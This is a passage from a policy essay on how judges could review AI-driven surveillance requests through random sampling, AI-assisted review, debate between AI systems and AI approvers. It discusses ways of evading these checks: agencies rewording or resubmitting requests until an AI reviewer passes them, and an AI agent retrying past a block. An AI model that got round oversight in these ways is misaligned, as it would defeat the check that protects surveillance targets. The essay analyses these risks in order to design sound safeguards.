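The programme was supposed both to correct errors and to measure accuracy, so each error the lawyers recorded lowered the board's measured accuracy. *Due Process and Mass Adjudication*, by Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues, concludes that the leniency served the board, which used the programme to placate Congress with an appearance of accuracy.

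Some of these problems continued after the study. In *VA Disability Benefits*, testimony for the Government Accountability Office (Congress's audit agency), Curda (2023) described a sample of about 300 draft decisions a month. The board calculated that this gave a yearly accuracy rate with a margin of error of about 1.5 percentage points. However, its reviewers counted only errors they considered "undebatable", and judges could ignore what they found. The board had also lost data, so the auditors could not verify its accuracy rates for two of the four years they examined. The margin of error covers only chance differences in which decisions are sampled, so a larger sample would not correct the accuracy rate if reviewers applied too soft a standard.

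This is a serious warning for anyone who wants to review only a sample of surveillance requests, but the board's lawyers could only advise, whereas a Judicial Commissioner who examined a held request could refuse it. The comparison also could not detect deterrence. If judges wrote every decision more carefully because any of them might be drawn for review, reviewed and unreviewed cases would have improved equally, and the comparison would still have shown no difference. A large improvement of that kind is unlikely, though, because over three recent years the court sent back about 80 percent of the board's decisions that veterans appealed.

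### Errors that repeat

The main argument for sampling AI-driven actions is that an AI system tends to repeat a mistake whenever the same circumstances recur. Suppose a system assumes that a phone belongs to the person who pays the bill, and therefore targets the wrong family member in one request out of 500, or 2,000 times in a million requests. A random sample of 7,000 requests will include about 14 of these errors, and the chance that it includes none is less than one in a million. Once a judge understands the mistake in one of them, the agency can search its records for every request that relied on the same assumption and correct all 2,000 errors.

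If 2,000 officers had each made a different mistake, the judge would find the same 14 and learn little about the other 1,986.

Human institutions also repeat errors. In 2024 the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO) inspected 11 Scottish prisons and found that in many cases staff monitored prisoners' calls and letters without clear guidance, so the prison service could not show that the monitoring was necessary and proportionate. IPCO gave the service 12 points for action. With AI, mistakes that would once have varied from one officer to the next also repeat.

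Repetition also strengthens deterrence. An officer who distorts the facts in one request has a 99.3 percent chance that no judge will read it, but an agency that runs a system with a common flaw can expect judges to come across the flaw every year. If a single discovery could suspend the system until the agency had traced every similar case, managers would have a strong reason to test the system before using it. The threat only works if the people who run the system care about the penalty. A memo to the agency, like the one the veterans' board sent its judges, would probably not be enough.

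One weakness of the argument is that reviewers can repeat their errors too. The 30 percent figure in the table assumes that a reviewer who overlooks one unlawful action has a fresh chance of catching the next. But if the family phone looks convincing in the first of the 14 files, it will probably look convincing in the other 13.

One advantage of sampling after the act is that investigators often know by then whether the system was right. A judge could ask whose voice was on the intercepted calls, which no one can know in advance. An approving body might draw two samples, one before the act to stop unlawful actions and one afterwards to compare the system's claims with what investigators found.

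Neither sample would catch everything. A flaw that appears only in rare circumstances may affect three people in a million, and a sample will almost always miss it. A sample of actions also cannot show what a system should have done but did not, such as investigating the government's allies.

### The person whose case nobody drew

Sampling does not directly protect someone whose case the computer did not pick, however well it works on average. British law now entitles the target of an interception warrant to a commissioner's decision on that warrant, and that decision is most of the protection the target has.

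American lawyers would call this a question of due process, the constitutional duty to treat people fairly before taking away their liberty or property. *Technological Due Process*, an article in the Washington University Law Review, explains that this duty requires agencies to give individuals notice and a chance to be heard. It also points out that automated systems combine decisions about individuals with rulemaking. A system that treats the bill-payer as the phone's user in effect applies a rule that nobody had a chance to argue against.

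One reason to value individual decisions is accuracy. Ames and colleagues trace the modern American approach to Goldberg v. Kelly, the 1970 case that required a hearing before officials cut off welfare payments, and say it rested on the belief that court-like rights would make decisions more accurate. They find that agencies with huge caseloads have struggled to achieve that accuracy. Marcus, Engstrom and Setzer (2026), writing about overloaded civil courts, argue that due process should also cover the institutional methods courts use to get decisions right at scale. On this view, a well-designed sample could be part of the due process the state owes people.

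But if judges stop only the unlawful requests they find, sampling may protect fewer people than a cursory review of every request. The British commissioners' 1,040 days would allow 28 seconds for each of a million requests, or 67 minutes for each of 7,000. If 1,000 of the million were unlawful, a random sample of 7,000 would include only about seven of them. A 28-second review of every request would catch ten if it detected just 1 percent of the unlawful ones. The advantage of sampling is that an hour is long enough to work out why a request was unlawful and to look for others like it.

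The other reason for an individual decision is that the state owes each person a judgment on the facts of their own case before it intrudes on them. An average across sampled cases can't satisfy this. Random selection is arguably a fair way to share out scarce judges, because it gives everyone an equal chance, but the people who aren't selected still get no decision.

The objection is therefore strong against replacing the double lock with a sample, but much weaker where people already have no right to a judge's decision. Officials made 320,539 decisions on communications data in 2024, nearly all without a judge. If a computer had held a random 1 percent of them for a commissioner to review, the reviews would have taken about 142 days at 20 minutes each, or 14 percent of the commissioners' time. Nobody would have lost any protection, and the commissioners would have had an independent measure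 of how well officials were deciding.

### Guessing which cases a judge will read

A sample does not deter anyone who can predict what it will include. In 2017, according to IPCO, authorities had to make certain materials available at least two weeks before an inspection of their communications data requests. Inspectors still chose which requests to read, but notice of a visit gives an office time to tidy its paperwork. IPCO also publishes its priority factors, which, like a published triage threshold, could help an AI system choose wording that avoids attention. Purely random selection defends against this because a request's wording doesn't affect its chance of being chosen.

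The agency should submit a final copy of every request, and the approving body should then draw the sample on a computer that the agency does not control. If the agency knew which requests a judge would read before it had finished writing them, it could take more care over those, and the sample would make the rest look better than they are.

Sampling before the act has another loophole. The agency finds out at once which requests the computer has held, so it could withdraw one and resubmit it with slightly different wording. If the computer holds one request in a hundred, the chance that it holds both versions is one in 10,000. An AI agent that retries whenever something blocks it might do this without intending to evade the judge. To close the loophole, the judge would have to read withdrawn requests too, and any new request against the same target would have to wait for the judge's ruling.

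## Reviewing with the help of AI

Sampling leaves most requests unread, but an AI system could read every one, including those the agency withdraws. In AI-assisted review, the system summarises, checks or argues about a request, and a human decides. Some of these jobs shift much more of the judgement to the machine than others and leave the judge less to verify.

### Five jobs for the machine

Suppose the National Crime Agency asks to hack the phones of a smuggling network and supplies a 300-page file. Reading all of it at 238 words a minute would take a commissioner more than six hours, so they might use an AI summary instead. Rodriguez (2025), a US judge writing about a voting-rights trial with thousands of pages of evidence, thinks AI summaries can be useful for testimony but handle some kinds of information poorly. If the summary gives page references, the commissioner can check every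 sentence in it, but can't check what it leaves out without reading the file. If page 212 records that the informant who supplied the phone numbers has been wrong twice before, and the summary omits this, the commissioner has no reason to turn to that page.

Checking the file for completeness and consistency takes less judgement. The system might flag that a phone number on page 4 differs from the one on page 90, or that the application never mentions less intrusive methods. The judge can confirm either problem in seconds. But when the system reports no problems, the judge has no specific passage to check and can only trust that the system didn't miss anything.

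A system could also search for similar past decisions. The judge can check whether the ones it finds really are similar, but can't tell which ones it missed. In Britain, commissioners refused 13 of about 7,215 requests in 2024, so ten decisions drawn at random from that year would all be approvals about 98 percent of the time. The ten closest matches to a new request would probably also be all or nearly all approvals, which would make approval seem normal for requests of this kind even if the new one is unusual. The system should therefore show the closest refusals separately.

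An AI system that argued against the request would fill a gap in both countries' procedures, since normally nobody represents the target. In the 2015 emergency case, Judge Boasberg had too little time to get an opposing brief from a lawyer, but an AI system could write one in minutes. The judge can check each objection against the file, and a bad objection wastes only the time it takes to reject it. If the system misses an objection, the judge is no worse off than today, unless a weak opposing brief makes the request look stronger than it is.

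The last job, recommending an outcome, shifts the most judgement from the judge to the AI. A judge can check the facts behind a recommendation, but proportionality depends on how much weight each fact deserves, and the file doesn't settle that. To verify the weighing, the judge would have to redo it.

### When the judge and the AI miss the same things

Suppose an AI system misses 10 percent of unlawful requests, a judge working alone misses 20 percent, and either of them can stop a request. Then

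*share missed by both = AI's miss rate × judge's miss rate on the requests the AI missed*

Of 1,000 unlawful requests, an AI that misses 10 percent will miss 100. If the judge misses 20 percent of unlawful requests and those mistakes are unrelated to the AI's, the judge will catch 80 of the 100, and 20 (2 percent of the total) will get through. If the judge catches nothing that the AI missed, all 100 will get through.

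Even the worse result is better than the 20 percent that a judge working alone would miss. But those 100 requests would tend to have something in common. They might all rest on false statements that read well, and an agency that discovered the pattern could write more requests like them.

A judge and an AI system will probably miss some of the same problems. Both read the same file, so neither can see a fact that the agency left out. A judge who reads only the system's summary will also miss anything the summary omits. And a judge who sees no warnings may search less carefully, which is one form of automation bias.

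The formula also assumes that the judge acts on every correct warning. In the breast-screening study described earlier, readers dismissed 13 correct AI warnings. If a judge dismissed one correct warning in ten, 9 percent of unlawful requests would get through, in addition to the 2 percent that the judge and the AI would both miss.

An approving body could add a second model from a different developer, but the two models may make many of the same mistakes. In 2025 Elliot Kim and three colleagues compared the mistakes of more than 350 language models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Models from the same developer made especially similar mistakes, but the more accurate models also tended to make similar mistakes even when they came from different developers. In the example above, a second model that caught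 half of the first one's misses would lower the miss rate from 10 percent to 5 percent, but one that caught only a tenth of them would lower it only to 9 percent.

Using a model from a different developer is still worthwhile, especially if the agency uses AI to write its requests. A model that wrote a plausible but unsupported paragraph about necessity may well find that paragraph plausible on review. To know how much the second model helps, the approving body would have to plant test requests and count how many flaws the second model and the judge each catch that the first model missed.

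### Who controls the approver's tools

Using models from different developers does not help much if the executive controls both. According to IPCO, the 2016 Act makes the Secretary of State responsible for providing commissioners with the staff, equipment and services that the Secretary of State considers necessary. IPCO's long-term aim is for its warrant system to join a cross-government process of "mutually supporting and integrated systems". This would reduce duplicated work, but if the shared systems included AI tools, the department whose minister signs many of the warrants could end up running the software that checks them.

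Whoever runs an AI system can change its instructions as well as its model. One added instruction to presume that the agency's facts are accurate could affect thousands of reviews without appearing in any of them. The operator may also be able to see which questions a commissioner asked and which objections the system raised. And if the agency had its own copy of the system, it could test drafts until one passed. If each rewording of an unlawful request had an independent 10 percent chance of passing, the chance that at least one of 20 rewordings would pass is about 88 percent.

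Ordinary courts face a milder version of this problem. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) is meant to guide senior judges in England and Wales as they work with the courts service and the Ministry of Justice on adopting AI. It requires any use of AI to safeguard judicial independence.

An approving body could run the model on its own computers. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) describes a project that did this for unemployment claims in Colorado. The state did not allow claimants' data to leave its secure computing environment, so the researchers used open-weight models, which anyone can download and run themselves. They accepted that a commercial model hosted elsewhere might perform better. An approving body that did the same would know which model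 it was using and when it changed. But it would need its own engineers, and IPCO has already had to delay improvements to its warrant system for lack of money.

### Checking debt claims in California

An experiment on American debt cases studied a setting similar to warrant review, in that the judge usually hears from only one side. Defendants respond in fewer than 9 percent of the debt collection cases filed in California. When they don't, the company that bought the debt can ask for a default judgment, and court staff have a few minutes to check about a dozen legal requirements. *AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi et al., 2026) audited 100 cases in which one court had granted a default judgment. Four had major defects that should have prevented any judgment, four should have led to a smaller award, and 37 needed to be amended before judgment.

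The researchers then built an assistant on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. For each requirement, it finds the relevant pages, extracts quotations and tables, and discards any it can't locate in the original documents. It uses the rest to recommend "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied", with an explanation that links to the source. The researchers designed it to let reviewers verify a recommendation rather than just read its account of its reasoning.

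After 80 minutes of training, 66 law students each reviewed 12 cases, spending up to ten minutes on each. Half of them, chosen at random, had an AI assistant. Their accuracy was about 4.9 percentage points higher than that of the other students, and they spent 26 percent less time on each requirement, about 36 seconds instead of 49.

For surveillance, though, the more important question is how many defects the students caught. The published rates imply these counts:

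| What the students checked | Defects present | Caught without AI | Caught with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment and legal time limit | 35 | 32 | 34 |
| Debtor's address | 24 | 18 | 16 |
| Request matches the original complaint | 19 | 11 | 18 |
| Balance owed | 17 | 14 | 13 |
| Who has owned the debt | 9 | 5 | 5 |
| Evidence that the debtor agreed to the debt | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 105 | 81 | 87 |

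The whole gain in defects caught came from comparing the request with the complaint. On everything else combined, students caught 69 defects with AI and 70 without. Accuracy rose mainly because false alarms fell from about 155 to about 85. Fewer false alarms help an applicant with a sound request, but the target benefits only when the reviewer catches a real defect. The counts are too small to show that the assistant made students worse at checking addresses or balances, but they do show that overall accuracy can rise with almost no change in the errors that matter most to the target.

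On four of the seven requirements, the students and the assistant together were more accurate than the assistant alone, so the students were not simply copying it. But they used it for only an afternoon. Worledge and colleagues warn that people may come to rely on it too much over weeks or months, and they plan a year-long study at the court before any permanent use.

If commissioners saved as much time as the students, their average of 65 minutes per request would fall to about 48. They could then handle about 35 percent more requests, or roughly 9,700 a year. To handle ten times as many requests as they do now, they would have to cut the average to six and a half minutes. When a person still decides each case, AI advice therefore adds much less capacity than one might expect, because checking becomes the slow part.

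### Judges in Pakistan and officials in Colorado

The largest experiment, *Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026), tested the effects of giving a whole court system an AI assistant. It randomly divided 1,559 Pakistani trial judges into three groups. The first got an assistant called JudgeGPT and training in how to use it, the second got the assistant but only a general course on technology and law, and the third got the course alone. In a district with a typical share of judges in the first group, courts resolved 1,848 more cases a year, an increase of 6.3 percent.

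The rate of appeals fell slightly, which suggests that quality did not suffer. That evidence is useful in Pakistan, where the losing side can appeal, but secret warrants would provide no equivalent. The experiment also measured how much the assistant helped overall, not whether judges noticed when it was wrong. In about a fifth of their requests, judges asked it to evaluate a decision or supply the reasoning, according to The Decoder's *An AI system helped Pakistani judges clear massive backlogs*. Judges with specific training were more likely to decide first and use the assistant to write up their reasons.

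The Colorado experiment shows that easier ways of testing AI can mislead. Officials there decide whether people who have lost their jobs qualify for benefits. The AI system suggested topics to follow up and drafted questions for the worker or employer. Officials rated it highly, and their work with it was substantially better than the work in the agency's past records. But a control group doing the same task without AI did just as well and as quickly. An agency that had relied on user satisfaction and a comparison with past work would have concluded that the system worked. The AI may have made different officials' work more consistent, which would have some value for an approving body whose judges' work varies.

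A 2023 study by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues isolated how people respond to bad advice, which none of the experiments above does. They gave 27 radiologists mammogram ratings that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. Very experienced radiologists gave the right rating 82 percent of the time when the advice was right and 46 percent when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80 and 20 percent. Experience helped a good deal, but wrong advice still made even the experts less accurate.

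Evidence from American criminal courts is more mixed. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, reports that judges in one trial followed a risk score's recommendations 70 percent of the time, while other studies found that judges often overrode the advice. Neither result shows whether judges deferred, since a judge who follows a recommendation may have agreed with it anyway. In a study of 62 judges, some did better than the algorithm, apparently because they had information it lacked and could tell which parts were useful. This is a reason to give commissioners access to an agency's underlying records, since they would have less to add if they saw only the AI's file.

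### Two AI systems arguing before a person

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed AI debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise systems that know more than they do. Two systems argue for opposite answers and a person picks the more convincing side. The researchers hoped that a lie would be harder to defend than to expose.

In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that reading written arguments for two competing answers did not help human judges answer hard questions about a text. Longer exchanges worked better. In a 2023 experiment led by Julian Michael, human debaters argued about a story that the judge could not read in full. Judges were right 84 percent of the time after a debate, compared with 74 percent after questioning a single adviser who might be arguing for the wrong answer. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues replaced the human debaters with language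 models, and human judges got 88 percent of the answers right, compared with 60 percent without help. In a 2025 experiment by Salman Rahman and colleagues, people assessing disputed claims about Covid-19 also did better after an AI debate than with one AI adviser.

Current warrant procedure is fairly similar to the single-adviser setup in the 2023 experiment, because only one side supplies the file. An opponent who could quote the passages in the file that weaken that side's case should help for the same reason that the second debater did.

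But those debaters had read the whole story, and the judge could rely on the quotations they used. Two AI systems arguing over a warrant would have only what the agency had put in the file. If an officer had invented an informant, they could debate the informant's reliability without discovering that the informant didn't exist. An opposing system would be far more useful if it could also search the agency's records. Most of the experiments also used questions with one correct answer, while reasonable judges can disagree about proportionality.

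### Which comes first

A judge could read the request and record a provisional decision before seeing the AI's advice. The judge could instead see the advice from the start, or see only the AI's objections and never a recommendation to approve.

Reviewers who make their own decision before seeing an AI's advice are less likely to follow bad advice. In a 2021 experiment with 199 people, Zana Buçinca and colleagues found that designs that made people think before accepting an AI's answer, such as asking for their own answer first, reduced their reliance on wrong advice. People liked these designs least. But in a 2022 study led by Riccardo Fogliato, veterinary radiologists who gave a provisional answer before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with the AI whether it was right or wrong, perhaps because they had become attached to their first answers. Deciding first did not make them slower.

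Showing the advice first works better when the judge can check it quickly. For a simple check, such as whether two phone numbers match, the judge doesn't need to form an independent impression first. The California students saw the assistant's recommendations and sources from the start, and saved the most time on requirements that would otherwise have meant searching many pages for a date or an amount.

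An AI that only raises objections never gives the judge a reason to stop reading. A wrong objection wastes some time, which is less serious than the loss of privacy the target could suffer from a wrong recommendation to approve. However, a judge might start to treat the absence of objections as approval, or the system might list so many trivial objections that the judge ignores them all. Limiting it to its three strongest objections, each with a page reference, would help with the second problem.

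On balance, the evidence favours having the AI go first on facts that the judge can check by looking, and having the judge decide necessity and proportionality before seeing the AI's objections. The judge should then have to answer those objections in writing, to avoid keeping an early opinion without reconsidering it. This conclusion relies heavily on experiments with images and debt files, and a trial with warrant judges could overturn it. The approach also saves the least time, since the judge still has to read enough of the file to form an opinion.

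### What courts and commissioners allow

IPCO began exploring AI tools for its own work in late 2024 and identified a few possible uses. It promised to keep a human in the loop and said it would not outsource decisions to AI. Its technical advisers have written a framework for judging whether an AI model is a proportionate tool for an investigation. According to IPCO (2025), the framework supports decision-makers but does not replace the legal test.

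The judiciary of England and Wales takes a similar position in its statement of 9 October 2026, which allows AI to support judicial decisions but not to replace them. *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use* (Rose, 2026) reports that the responsible judge must review, verify and approve every AI output used in judicial work, and remains fully accountable. Judges may use only approved tools, with web access switched off and data kept in the UK. The courts have piloted AI for tasks such as summarising, building chronologies and analysing documents.

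The duty to verify every output is sensible for a chronology, where each date has a source. It is harder to apply to a summary, because a judge can verify that it omits nothing important only by reading the whole document, which defeats the purpose of the summary. In practice, judges will presumably check the statements in a summary and trust that nothing important is missing. Wiggin's *AI and the Judiciary* explains that earlier guidance for the same judges nevertheless treats summarising as one of the safer uses of AI, and warns against using AI for legal research or analysis.

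In September 2026, Quebec courts set limits on judges' use of generative AI. Judges may use it for some supporting tasks, but not in place of their own reasoning, assessment of evidence or deliberation (Saint-Arnaud, 2026, *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges' reasoning*). This seems to rule out asking AI to recommend outcomes. It is less clear whether judges may ask it for opposing arguments, since a system that challenges the evidence also has to assess it.

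American judges are adopting AI faster than the judiciary is writing rules for it. According to PYMNTS's *Study Finds 60% of Federal Judges Incorporate AI in Court Work* (2026), 60 percent of federal judges who responded to a survey said they used at least one generative AI tool in their work. That figure doesn't distinguish occasional, minor use from routine drafting of orders. Some judges use AI to draft rulings, though those who spoke to Minnesota Lawyer (2026) said they did not rely on it to decide the outcome. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are close to shelving a judicial effort to write rules for AI. Individual states are acting separately. For example, the Illinois Supreme Court (2026) created a permanent 18-member committee in November to recommend safeguards, training and oversight for AI in its courts.

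AI drafting would also undermine the idea of asking judges for a specific reason with each approval. If an AI system can produce a specific, well-written reason in seconds, the reason no longer shows that the judge read what they approved.

### A thorough reader or a borrowed signature

The first argument for AI review is that people do this work poorly when there is a lot of it. In Utah, the median judge spent three minutes on a warrant application. In California, Worledge and colleagues examined 100 cases with requests for default judgment. Six had major defects, but the court had not rejected any of the 100 on the requirements the researchers checked. An AI assistant was more accurate than unaided students on every requirement, even though the students had more time than court staff get.

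An AI system can read all 300 pages of every file as fast as the files arrive, and it doesn't get tired or worry about annoying officers it will deal with again. It can also compare files, so it might notice when several agencies' requests all depend on one unexamined suspicion. If approving bodies refused to use such a system, some people would remain under unlawful surveillance that it would have caught.

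Critics can accept all of this and still object to calling the result judicial approval. At a hundred times today's volume, a British commissioner would have 39 seconds for each warrant, enough to read a short recommendation but not to open the pages it cites. The public would believe that a senior judge had considered the warrant, when the AI system had made the decision and the judge had only signed it and accepted the blame. If the state automated approval openly, the public would at least know that an AI system was making the decisions.

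Which side is right depends on the volume of requests. A judge with 48 minutes for each request can check the AI's main claims and think about proportionality, so the AI adds to the judge's review, but when the judge has only 39 seconds, the AI replaces that review. For volumes in between, an approving body could test whether judges are still reviewing requests by planting errors in the AI's recommendations. If judges approve the faulty recommendations as often as the sound ones, their approval isn't working as a check on the AI.

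### Could an AI system be the second lock?

If judges add nothing when they have many requests to review, a government might ask why it needs them. British and American law require a judge today, but a legislature could change that.

Some experiments suggest that AI systems apply legal rules more consistently than judges do. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-4o an appeal in an invented war crimes case that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. They varied whether the defendant seemed sympathetic and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Sympathy for the defendant influenced the judges but not GPT-4o, which followed precedent. *Silicon Formalism* (2026), a follow-up based on a different case, reports that GPT-5 reached the legally correct outcome every time, while judges did so 52 percent of the time. Today's models are considerably more capable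 than GPT-4o or GPT-5.

These results support using AI to check whether a request meets a clear rule, but they are weaker evidence that AI should approve surveillance. In the war crimes experiment, the model received four versions of a single case and could take the facts as given. But a warrant judge's hardest problem is often that the facts may be false. A system that perfectly applied the law to the Louisville officers' application might have caught the missing evidence for a no-knock entry, but it would have accepted their lies. Judges are also sometimes right to depart from precedent, particularly when an agency wants to use a new technique that earlier judges had not considered.

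A government could test an AI approver on 100,000 sample requests before using it, which it could not do with a person. But the AI would repeat any error in every similar case, while 13 commissioners would make some different mistakes. Much of a judge's value as a second lock comes from being able to refuse a minister and keep the job, whereas the minister's department could replace a model overnight with one that refuses less often. To give the model similar independence, a legislature would have to put it under the approving body's control and require that body's consent to every change.

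A safer arrangement would let an AI system refuse a request or send it to a judge, but never approve one. The system could then delay lawful surveillance by mistake, but it could not authorise anything unlawful. The agency could appeal to a commissioner against a wrong refusal. Judges would still have to review every request that passed, so the arrangement would add a check but do little to reduce their workload unless the system stopped a lot of bad requests.

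The argument for letting an AI system approve actions is strongest when no person could act in time. A cyber agent that must respond in seconds already operates under a general approval, and nobody checks whether each response stays within the terms of that approval. A second AI system, controlled by the approving body, could hold any response that exceeded those terms. Judges would approve the terms beforehand and read the record of responses afterwards. The target would get less protection than if a judge decided on each response, but more than from the general approval alone.
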